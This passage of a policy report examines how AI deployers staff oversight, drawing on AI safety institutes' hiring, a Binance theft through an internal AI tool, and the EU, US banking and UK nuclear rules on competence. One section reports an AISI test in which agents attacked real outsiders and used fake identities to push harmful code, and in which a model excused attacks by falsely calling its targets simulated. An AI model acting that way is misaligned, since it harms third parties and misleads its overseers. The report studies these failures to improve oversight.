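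A theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, shows how much an internal AI tool's access can matter. Thieves took $6.34 billion on 29 October 2026, according to *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (Slashdot, 2026). *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of the company's own AI tools. They had compromised engineers' computers for months, and they used the AI tool to reach the systems that control the exchange's funds (Radar Digital, *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview*, 2026). Binance later rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials (Cabral, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, 2026).

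The thieves hijacked the tool, so someone checking its answers for mistakes might have found none. The useful precaution would have been to ask beforehand what an intruder could do with the tool's access. Narrower access might not have stopped the thieves, though, because they already controlled engineers' computers and could have looked for another route. Binance is a technology company with its own engineers, so this case also shows that in-house expertise doesn't guarantee safety.

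The unauthorised withdrawals continued for nearly four hours, at an average of more than $26 million a minute, so a review the next morning would have come too late. The benefits agency faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If its agent posts a claimant's new address to an estranged husband, nobody can take the letter back. The agency can require approval before irreversible actions and check the others afterwards. If 2% of an agent's 10,000 daily actions are irreversible, that means 200 approvals a day, or about 17 hours of work at five minutes each. Staff have to decide which actions need approval, and *VITAL* warns that badly placed approval points weaken human review.

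For the other actions, the agency depends on the agent's log. An engineer can see from the log that the agent opened four records and sent one letter, but it may take a caseworker to see that the claim required only one of those records. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, find that existing logging tools often mix technical measures with information about the work itself. They recommend designing the tools so that technical teams and subject experts can each do their part, and involving non-technical officials in designing any screen they will use to supervise an agent.

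Schmitz and colleagues also interviewed six officials from German federal, state and municipal agencies about how they oversee digital projects. Specialist units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility could often veto a project. But they were involved mainly at set points, such as when a project started or used a new kind of data, and few organisations treated oversight as continuous after approving a system. An AI agent can take thousands of actions between two such points. Relations between the units and project teams were often adversarial, and some officials reduced the scope of their projects before showing them to the units. Projects went more smoothly when a joint team included both sides.

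Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments that use agents will have to do much of the oversight themselves, with some central supervision. The evidence is thin, since all six officials had taken a course that one of the researchers coordinated, and they mostly described conventional projects. But they also said that staff outside the digital units had few digital skills and heavy workloads, and saw supervising imperfect tools as an extra burden. These problems are probably common elsewhere. If the benefits agency wants its caseworkers to read an agent's logs, it will have to train them and give them fewer claims to process.

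## How are AI safety institutes staffed, and can ordinary deployers hire such people?

Trained caseworkers can read an agent's log, but the benefits agency would still need somebody who can design tests and find out why results have changed. Since 2023, governments have recruited people with these skills for *AI safety institutes*, public bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Some of these bodies now use other names. Their job advertisements, budgets and incident reports give some idea of what this expertise costs and what a well-staffed team can still miss.

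### What the institutes do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's science department. It tests leading models before and after their release, advises policymakers and funds outside research. Its researchers study, for example, how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and how reliably models behave as intended. Developers let AISI test unreleased models, but it has no regulatory powers.

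Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The center was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The UK's AISI reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. These figures are undated but fairly recent, since they appear beside the name of an interim director appointed in September 2025. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, put AISI's funding at almost six times that of the US centre, CAISI, and its staff at more than three times. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's.

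The two ratios differ mainly because only one counts a loan. Congress gives the US centre $10 million a year. Transformer also counts $5 million a year from a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which brings the total to $15 million. At $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is about $88 million, which is 5.9 times the $15 million total and 8.8 times the $10 million from Congress alone.

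When the European Commission set up its AI Office in May 2024, it planned to employ more than 140 people, including technologists, lawyers and economists. It needed the lawyers and economists because the office also helps to enforce the EU's AI law. Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute.

An institute's headcount is a poor guide to its influence. According to Transformer, the US centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has to listen to it. In June 2026 the government restricted two Anthropic models. The centre seems to have tested one of them days earlier, with little effect on the decision. The administration also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments that month. The specialists at Phoenix were in a similar position.

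### How much is enough for an institute?

In May 2026 IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated what the US centre needs. It listed the tasks the government had given the centre, worked out how many staff each would require, and compared the result with similar organisations, including AISI. It put the cost of each staff member at about $350,000 a year, of which $195,200 was salary. It estimated that a minimal centre would cost $26 million a year, and one that could do all its tasks $84 million.

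Most of that money goes on staff. IFP added only 8% of staff and overhead costs for computing power, and 10% for contracts and grants. It assumed six to ten technical staff for each support worker. It expected the centre to need most of its engineers early, to build tests that could then run for years without major changes. That last assumption looks optimistic for a deployer, whose rules, claimants and vendor can all change within a year.

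IFP's method is more useful to a deployer than its totals, because any organisation can list its tasks and ask who would do each one. The totals depend heavily on how much the centre is supposed to cover. IFP also calculated that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the UK institute's share of government spending, but that calculation is based on national budgets, not need. During work on a bill in mid-2026, Representative Jay Obernolte proposed $100 million for the centre, then withdrew the amendment. According to FedScoop, he said it wasn't possible to know exactly what the centre would need.

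### How the UK hired its researchers

AISI began in 2023 as a government taskforce. It reported in February 2024 that 23 researchers had joined since October, and in May that it had more than 30. It has since at least tripled that number.

AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a job advertisement that seems to date from 2026, sets out how it pays them. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. Each consists of ordinary civil service base pay and a "technical allowance":

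| Level | Base pay | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £29,280–£39,280 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |

The allowance is part of the salary, and staff can spend it as they like. It makes up 45% to 55% of the total, so AISI pays roughly twice the base rate. On base pay alone, a researcher at the highest level would earn £68,770, about what AISI pays in total at the lowest level. The employer also pays 28.97% of base pay into a pension. Someone on £110,000 at level 5 would therefore cost about £126,000 a year, not counting payroll taxes, equipment and office space.

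American institutes face a similar limit. The ordinary federal pay scale in Washington stopped at $195,200 in 2025, about £147,000 at the same exchange rate, according to IFP. IFP thinks the centre will have to use special pay rules to pay its senior researchers more than that and compete with industry.

Besides the salary, the advertisement offers early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, freedom to publish, and work with the Prime Minister's AI adviser. A benefits agency might match the salary for one person, but it can't give that person early access to unreleased models.

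AISI also had to change how it hired. British civil service appointments normally require fair and open competition, which takes time. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates these appointments, explains in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* that AI specialists are used to starting work about a week after they apply. The law allows exceptions where the needs of the civil service justify them. From 2024 the commission gave AISI "Class Approvals", which let it hire a small number of people outside the normal competition if the type of role and the method of selection met set conditions.

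AISI had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on its use of the approvals. The commission publishes the exceptions it approves for senior grades. It later let AISI's department use more approvals, and has extended the approach to other organisations.

A benefits agency would find it harder to justify a hiring exception than AISI's department did. The department argued that it had an urgent strategic goal and that nobody elsewhere in government had the necessary skills. An agency that wants an analyst to sample claims can't easily argue either. Such exceptions also provide specialists only for a fixed period, so the agency could soon be recruiting again.

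The commission's account comes from the two bodies that ran the scheme and omits how long the recruits stayed. AISI now describes Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal as its former chief scientist and former research director, although they may have changed roles rather than left. Its careers page lists no vacancies under technical roles, but advertises for an engineer to work on the institute's own workplace technology.

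### What it took to diagnose one incident

In July 2026 AISI was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity exercise on simulated networks, which it ran 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in ten of those runs an agent acted on the real internet against people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and created fake identities to press for its approval. The project's human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

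The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when its security team, using general network monitoring, saw unusual data leaving a test system. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the exercise itself as it ran. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alarm. To do this, they needed to understand network traffic, read an agent's record and have the authority to stop the work, but they did not yet need to know why the model had acted as it did.

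Over the following hours and days, staff reviewed all 122 runs to establish the extent of the problem, scanning the records with software and having experts read them. AISI notified the affected parties it had identified and worked with the host of the software project to remove what the agent had left behind.

Staff also looked for causes in their own set-up and found several. To measure the models' full abilities, AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude it could not solve the exercise by permitted means. But an agent also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

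*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the model's own part in the incident. The researchers rebuilt the exercise as a simulation, ran models in it, examined their written reasoning and questioned them about what the exercise allowed. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems.

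Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor. Someone who reads "these people are simulated" in an agent's log might dismiss an attack as a misunderstanding. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence against a model even when its reasoning mentions a simulation.

The investigation has six named authors and came out on 23 October, 87 days after the alarm. The total hours of work can't be calculated from these figures, because the six presumably had other duties, and they were not the only people working on it. AISI (2026) describes separate work to improve the security and monitoring of its tests, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the developer's own analysis of the nine runs in which its model misbehaved. AISI also planned an outside review by METR,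 an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

A developer can search records on a scale that no deployer could match. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in some other tests, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of records that contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A small agency could also miss an incident by leaving relevant records out of its search.

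Expertise didn't prevent the incident at AISI. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were less capable, and by its own account "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Its staff could presumably have built a monitor for the exercise beforehand, since they began building one afterwards. A deployer with good analysts could make the same mistake if nobody is responsible for checking whether its precautions are still adequate as models change.

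### What a deployer can learn from the institutes

If the benefits agency's agent started writing to the wrong people, someone at the agency would have to handle the first hour, as at AISI, by noticing the problem, stopping the agent and finding out which claimants it had written to. Soon afterwards, someone would have to check the instructions and permissions the agency had given the agent for mistakes. The agency could leave the question of why the model behaves like that to the developer or an institute, since the agency couldn't retrain the model whatever the answer was.

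Safety institutes' headcounts are a poor guide to how many people a deployer needs. AISI's researchers study many models and many dangers, and they try to find the worst a model can do. An agency wants to know how one product performs on one kind of work. It has less access to the model than AISI, but it has much better evidence about how the model performs in its own work, because it has old claims with known outcomes and caseworkers who can judge new ones. AISI's tests of whether a model can attack computer networks wouldn't show whether the same model misreads a payslip.

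The skills differ as well. AISI's advertisement lists hands-on research with language models, papers at leading conferences and clean code for machine learning experiments as examples of what AISI wants. The agency's analyst needs some of that coding skill, but has more use for sampling, knowledge of the agency's data and the patience to read logs with a caseworker. Most deployers can therefore look for a good data analyst rather than outbid AISI for a researcher. They may still lose the analyst to AISI, which pays about double the civil service base rate.

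Deployers can also use some of what the institutes produce. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for testing language models, along with tools for following what an agent did and for deciding when a test has run long enough. An analyst who can program could adapt these tools to the agency's claims without being able to build them from scratch, though caseworkers would still have to supply the right answers.

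### Empty posts

The US Department of Defense, a large deployer, tried to set up a specialist team, the Responsible AI Division, to build trust in its AI through testing and monitoring. The division, part of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The department had 378 uses of AI at that time, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

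That is 126 uses for each person in post, or about 38 if all ten posts were full. Neither ratio measures the workload, because the central office provides guidance, which the armed services and agencies carry out with their own staff. But oversight by these local teams had gaps too. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that when GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each, three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. The ten cases were not a representative sample.

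The department attributed the seven empty posts to restructuring rather than to competition from technology companies. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which quotes the auditor's findings, reports that the office was "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" during the restructuring. Higher salaries wouldn't have filled the posts while the office wasn't trying to hire. The council that coordinated the work also didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because officials gave priority to other things.

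Other deployers report trouble finding people. GAO found that the Department of Veterans Affairs, which increased its uses of AI between 2023 and 2024, had difficulty hiring and developing staff to work on them and lacked technical resources and money. GAO has also recommended that the Pentagon finish defining and identifying its AI workforce. Until it does, nobody can calculate how many of its AI specialists leave each year or how many more it needs.

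Politics can drive technical staff away faster than low pay does. At a congressional hearing reported by PYMNTS, members questioned the loss of nearly 500 federal technology employees while the government was recruiting for its new US Tech Force scheme. One representative said that technologists were "very nervous about working in government". The US centre for AI standards also lost a new director within days in April 2026 and his replacement after a few months, and by November it still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News.

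Turnover matters more in a small team than in a large one. If an analyst stays for two years on average and the agency takes six months to find a replacement, the post is empty for 6 months out of every 30, or 20% of the time. If analysts stayed for four years, it would be empty for 6 months out of 54, or 11% of the time. Cutting the search to three months would have the same effect, since 3 out of 27 is also 11%. AISI's faster hiring is therefore worth copying even for an employer that can't raise its pay.

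With two such posts, both would be empty at once only 4% of the time if their vacancies were independent. Often they aren't, because a pay freeze or a reorganisation affects everyone. In May 2025 the US Defense Secretary cut the office that oversees weapons testing from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, as Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports. This was not an AI team, but any deployer that relies on contractors as a reserve could lose them and its staff in the same budget cut.

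### Borrowing, contracting and retraining

An organisation that can't hire a specialist may be able to borrow one. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites experts to join the US centre as guest researchers as well as employees. American agencies can also lend one another staff. IFP regards such loans as a stopgap that would not be enough even for the minimal centre it costed, though an agency with one system needs far less. The benefits agency might borrow a university statistician for six months to design its sampling and train an analyst to run it. Without that analyst, the sampling would probably lapse when the loan ended.

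Contractors suit work that needs rare skills for a short time, such as a security test of an agent. IFP budgets for them as a supplement at the US centre, at a tenth of staff and overhead costs. This planning assumption isn't based on measured results, but it is consistent with the finding that states relying more on consultants tend to pay more for their roads.

Retraining starts with people who already know the organisation. GAO must audit other agencies' use of AI and also uses AI itself, and its IT unit has lost many staff. *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026) reports that GAO's plan for 2027 to 2032 combines more training for existing staff with faster hiring of specialists in AI and data science.

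Under GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), published in August, every employee is to gain a basic understanding of AI through compulsory and optional courses, which GAO will keep revising as AI changes. A network of staff from across the office, set up in 2023, already runs training sessions and works together on audits that involve AI. In June 2026 GAO restored the post of chief technology officer, whose job includes assessing new technology. GAO rates its progress on the workforce as "developing", the middle of three stages. In August it was still writing the courses and working out what AI staff it needed, so there are no results yet.

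The trial with physicians in Pakistan suggests that basic courses alone are unlikely to produce an overseer. A more promising plan would be to give months of supervised practice on the agency's own system to a caseworker who is good with figures, or to a statistician who already works on benefit claims. Neither would meet AISI's requirements for a researcher, but both would already know the claims. The agency would have to release them from most of their present work and pay them enough to stay once they had skills that other employers want.

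## What do laws and supervisors require a deployer's own staff to know?

A caseworker who has spent six months learning to sample claims may be the overseer the benefits agency needs, but the agency also has to satisfy the law. Four sets of rules cover situations close to a deployer's: the EU's AI Act, the White House's instructions to US federal agencies, US guidance for banks that use statistical models, and the UK nuclear regulator's guide on site operators that use contractors. The questions for each are who has to be competent and in what, how they show it, and whether the organisation can pay outsiders to be competent on its behalf.

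### The European Union's AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to *high-risk* systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, education and access to essential public services. That list would probably cover a system that scores benefit claims, even if a caseworker approved each score. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat human involvement as irrelevant to the classification.

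Article 26 of the act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers of these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give those people the support they need. Deployers must also follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff use it as instructed, they must tell the vendor and the authorities and suspend it, so someone on the staff needs the power to switch it off.

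The article doesn't say how much competence is "necessary". Article 14 comes closest, but it is addressed to the vendor. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the vendor must supply the system in a form that lets the overseers understand its abilities and limits and monitor it, including for unexpected performance. Under the next clause, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias.

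The vendor therefore influences what the deployer's staff need to know. Under Article 26, the deployer is expected to carry out the oversight measures the vendor indicates, and a vendor that wants its product to seem easy to run has a reason to indicate few. The deployer can organise its resources as it likes, and neither article requires the overseers to be employees or to pass a test.

A second rule, Article 4, originally required deployers of any AI system to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, softened this from 27 July 2026. Deployers must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. Lawmakers said they made the change because of the burden on companies, particularly smaller ones. White & Case's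 *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* advises businesses to keep records of the measures they take. An agency that ran a short course for everyone would probably comply, regardless of how much its staff learned.

The omnibus also now lets deployers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to test for and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. Auditors of New York's hiring tools often lacked such data. Deployers don't have to run these tests, but those that do must secure the data and delete it afterwards.

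The literacy rule is already in force, but the duties in Articles 14 and 26 are not:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, with the softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Competent oversight of listed uses, such as hiring and public services | 2 December 2027 |
| Competent oversight of AI that is a safety component of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

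Other systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. A private employer that keeps an unchanged hiring tool may therefore never come under Article 26. How many systems stay exempt will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on vendors' quality management. The Commission planned to produce guidelines in 2026 on deployers' obligations, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. "Necessary competence" is most likely to be explained in those guidelines.

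### US federal agencies

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs federal agencies' management, issued memoranda M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* finds that M-25-21 gives guidance similar to the Biden administration memorandum it replaced.

M-25-21 focuses on *high-impact* AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The earlier memorandum had separate categories for rights and safety. An analyst quoted in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* expected the single category to be easier for agencies because they have to make only one determination.

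Before launching a high-impact system, agencies must test it and write an impact assessment. They must also monitor the system and provide human oversight. Its operators need enough training to interpret its output, act on it and manage the risks. The training should be specific to the product and repeated periodically. This is more precise than the European literacy rule, because a general course on AI would not be enough.

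The memorandum also says that an agency that can't see a system's inner workings must find another way to test it. The agency can, for example, send the system queries and examine the answers, or give the vendor test cases and get the results back. When the vendor runs the test, the agency still has to choose the cases and know the right answers.

Each agency has a chief AI officer, who can waive these requirements for a particular system. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the officers as "change agents" and advocates for AI. The person responsible for promoting AI in the agency can therefore also exempt a system from its safeguards. The executives in charge of Phoenix had a similar conflict of interest.

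In December 2025, OMB added a third memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies for large language models. Their contracts must require compliance with the administration's "Unbiased AI Principles", and staff need a way to report outputs that violate them. The memorandum lapses after two years unless OMB extends it. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* lists the documents that vendors have to supply, including user guides and descriptions of how they trained the model and how it scored in tests. The memorandum doesn't set a standard for the staff who read these documents.

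Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, still treats M-25-21 as current in mid-2026. Caputo cites a federal inventory of 3,611 uses of AI, 445 (12%) of them high-impact, and observes that the government is cutting its expert workforce while adopting AI faster. An agency can therefore include the required training in its policies but have too few staff to take it.

### Banks and the models they buy

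Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, spot money laundering and estimate how much they could lose in a bad year. In 2011 two American bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued joint guidance (SR 11-7) on the risk that a model is wrong or that a bank misuses it. Insurers, asset managers and financial technology companies adopted the guidance's ideas too, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance site.

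The central idea is *effective challenge*, which the guidance defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties". These people must be able to find a model's limitations and get it changed, which, according to the guidance, takes competence, the right incentives and influence. Competence means the technical knowledge to criticise the model. Incentives are better when the challengers are independent of the people who built the model and gain nothing from its approval. Influence means that the organisation acts on what the challengers find, which Phoenix did not do even though its challengers were competent.

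The guidance applied the same principles to models that a bank bought. The bank had to *validate* them, which means checking that they work as intended for the bank's own purposes, even if the vendor kept the code secret. The bank could learn only part of what it needed from the code, because a well-built model can still fail if the bank uses it on borrowers unlike those in the vendor's data. Only the bank knows who its borrowers are, and it loses the money if their loans go bad.

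A bank that can't read the code can still study the model from outside. Suppose it buys a model that estimates each borrower's chance of default, meaning failure to repay. Its own staff can use these checks:

- *Documents from the vendor.* The bank asks what the model is for, what data the vendor used, how it performed in tests and where it does badly.
- *Sensitivity analysis.* Staff change one input at a time and watch the output. If they raise an applicant's income by 10% and the estimated risk goes up, they have found something to ask the vendor about.
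- *Outcomes analysis.* Staff compare predictions with results. If the model gives each of 5,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 100 should default, give or take ten by chance if the cases are independent. If 150 default, something is wrong.
- *Benchmarking.* Staff compare the model with another one, such as a simple formula based on income and existing debts. If the formula also predicted 100 defaults, the economy may have turned. If it predicted 145, the bank is paying for a model that does worse than a spreadsheet.

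Most of this would work for the benefits agency. Its analyst could reorder a claimant's payslips to see whether the score changes, then compare the scores with what caseworkers decide after reading the files. Outcomes analysis would be harder, because the agency may never learn about fraud it missed, whereas a bank eventually learns who has defaulted.

Banks could hire outsiders to validate a model, but someone inside the bank had to be able to understand and evaluate their work and make sure the bank dealt with the problems they found. The guidance also advised banks to keep as much knowledge of a vendor's model in-house as possible, in case the contract ended or the vendor went out of business.

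The banking agencies rescinded this guidance on 17 April 2026 and issued a replacement, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains. A summary of the new text by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of the agencies, still includes independent challenge and oversight of vendors (*Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). But the FDIC also stated that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", as quoted in RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026).

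The replacement also excludes generative and agentic AI models, though it covers conventional ones, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. Most deployers are now buying the excluded kinds. Leung (2026) reports in *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7* that the agencies planned to ask the public separately for information on AI model risk. A bank can still use the 2011 methods on a chatbot, but it isn't expected to under this guidance.

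### Nuclear sites

A British nuclear operator, or *licensee*, may use contractors for much of its work but remains responsible for safety. Its site licence requires it to have adequate staff and money. In *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains to its inspectors how to judge this. The guidance treats the "intelligent customer" as a matter of safety rather than value for money.

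Under the guide, a licensee keeps a *core safety capability* in-house, meaning the knowledge, experience and staff it needs to control and oversee safety at all times. This includes people who understand the plant's design and its *safety case*, the documented argument that the plant is safe. It also includes intelligent customers for any contracted work that could affect safety.

ONR considers direct employment the most secure arrangement but does not insist on it. A licensee's own capability can include *embedded contractors*, whom it has trained and who work under its procedures much as employees do. It can never include the company that designed the plant. A new operator may at first depend on the designer for most of its knowledge, but it needs a plan to take over that knowledge as the project advances. By the same reasoning, an AI vendor's engineers would not count towards a deployer's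 own capability, however long they had worked with it.

The guide is also the most specific of the four about what staff don't need to know. When contractors prepare part of a safety case, the licensee's staff don't necessarily need to know enough to do the detailed analysis themselves. But they must be able to check that the contractors are qualified and used a suitable method and the right data. They must also understand the limits of the analysis, challenge it, and lead the presentation of the argument to the regulator.

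Inspectors test this by asking licensees how they knew they needed outside expertise, how they wrote the specification and judged the bids, why the contractor was suitable, and how they decided that the finished work was good enough. Licensees must also list the posts that carry these duties, plan for the loss of anyone who is the only person able to do a job, and carry out a formal handover when such a person leaves. The board is the ultimate intelligent customer, and ONR expects board members to have training for that role.

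ONR names four cases in which decisions about contractors contributed directly to events or near misses: the construction of reactors at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland, the 2005 fire at the Buncefield oil depot and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion. ONR picked these cases after the failures had happened, so, like the IT projects, they can't show how many accidents the rule prevents.

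### Which wording gives a usable threshold?

The four regimes answer the opening questions as follows. The column for banks describes the 2011 guidance, because the replacement is less prescriptive.

| | EU AI Act | US federal agencies | US banks (2011) | UK nuclear sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be competent | People who oversee a high-risk system | People who operate a high-impact system | People who challenge models, and whoever receives outside validators' work | Holders of listed posts, and the board |
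| In what | Not defined; Article 14 points to the system's limits and unexpected performance | Interpreting this product's output and acting on it | Finding a model's limits and weak assumptions | Specifying, supervising and judging outside work |
| How they show it | No set method | The agency documents its practices | Validation reports, which examiners can read | They explain their decisions to an inspector |
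| Whether outsiders can do it | Yes | Vendors can run some tests | Yes, if an insider can evaluate the work | Outsiders can do the analysis; the intelligent customer must be part of the organisation |

Article 26 doesn't define how much competence is "necessary", so "necessary competence" can't serve as a threshold on its own. If the benefits agency sent its caseworkers on a two-hour course and called the result sufficient, we couldn't tell from Article 26 whether it was. Article 14 helps a little, because an overseer who has to notice unexpected performance needs to see results from many claims. A caseworker who sees 50 a week could not do that alone.

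ONR's wording is the most useful because it describes something staff either can or cannot do, and it limits how much expertise they need. Under it, the benefits agency's analyst and contract manager would have to be able to explain to a well-informed outsider why the cut-off is where it is, which of the vendor's tests are relevant to the agency's claims, and what result would make them reject an update. Repeating what the vendor had told them would not be enough, but they would not need to be able to train a model.

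The bank guidance also requires influence, which a test of knowledge can't detect. An analyst could answer all of those questions correctly and still have no way to stop a bad update. The EU's word "authority" serves the same purpose. The best available standard for a deployer is probably ONR's test of explanation combined with the bank guidance's conditions of independence and influence.

ONR's test would be harder to use for AI. It depends on an inspector who knows enough to recognise a bad answer, and few regulators have many inspectors who know AI that well. A nuclear licensee also has a safety case for its staff to explain, while most deployers have no comparable document. None of the four regimes sets a minimum number of staff.

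### What is known about compliance?

Article 26 doesn't apply yet, so nobody can measure compliance with it. The literacy rule does apply, but it no longer requires a particular level of literacy, so a regulator could find few breaches except among deployers that did nothing. In the United States, agencies had until April 2026 to document their safeguards for high-impact AI. The inventory that Caputo cites counts the systems but doesn't measure whether the people who run them could spot a fault. Congress's auditors found gaps in monitoring at the Pentagon, though only in a small sample.

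American bank examiners know much more about how banks validate their models, but their findings on individual banks are confidential, so outsiders can't easily compare banks that took effective challenge seriously with those that only filled in the forms. The 2026 change may also give examiners less to record. For nuclear sites, ONR's guide sets out what inspectors should look for but doesn't report how often licensees fall short. The regimes therefore show what experienced supervisors consider necessary, which is weaker evidence than a measured effect on failures.

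### Do these rules favour large organisations?

Competent oversight has a minimum cost that doesn't shrink with the organisation. Suppose that minimum is £100,000 a year. That is about 38p a claim for the benefits agency, which handles 5,000 claims a week, but £9.62 a claim for a council that handles 200. If the law required both to employ the same experts, the council might have to give up the system, and vendors might be left with only large customers. The omnibus partly reflects this concern. Besides softening the literacy rule, it lowers the cap on fines for somewhat larger companies and directs the Commission to consider the needs of small companies and local public authorities when it writes its guidelines.

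The usual reply is that duties can scale with risk. ONR lets licensees oversee work more closely the more it matters to nuclear safety. The new bank guidance is also meant to fit each bank's size, complexity and model risk, and Schneider Downs' *Banking Agencies Revise Model Risk Management Guidance* notes that practices suited to large banks may not suit smaller ones. On this approach, a council would need very little expertise to oversee AI that drafts replies to questions about opening hours, but much more to oversee AI that decides whose benefits to delay.

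But the rules sometimes use an organisation's size as a stand-in for risk. The Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026) expects the new bank guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. RiskTemplate puts the earlier threshold at $1 billion. Size is a reasonable guide to how much damage a failing bank could do to the economy, but a poor guide to how much a wrong decision hurts the person who is refused a loan. Similarly, a claimant whose money arrives six weeks late is harmed just as much by a small council as by a large one.

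Scaling the requirements to the risk also means that someone has to judge the risk, and an organisation without expertise may judge it badly. The EU avoids part of this problem by listing high-risk uses in the law, while American agencies mostly decide for themselves which systems are high-impact. A small council could look up its use on a list more easily than it could assess the dangers of a language model.

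ONR's guide scales oversight to the hazard but makes no allowance for a licensee's small size. An operator that can't maintain the core capability has to get it some other way, for instance through embedded contractors, or not do the work. For a council, the equivalents would be sharing an analyst who knows its claims and procedures, or not using AI for decisions that nobody there can check.

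## How much in-house capacity is enough for a given use?

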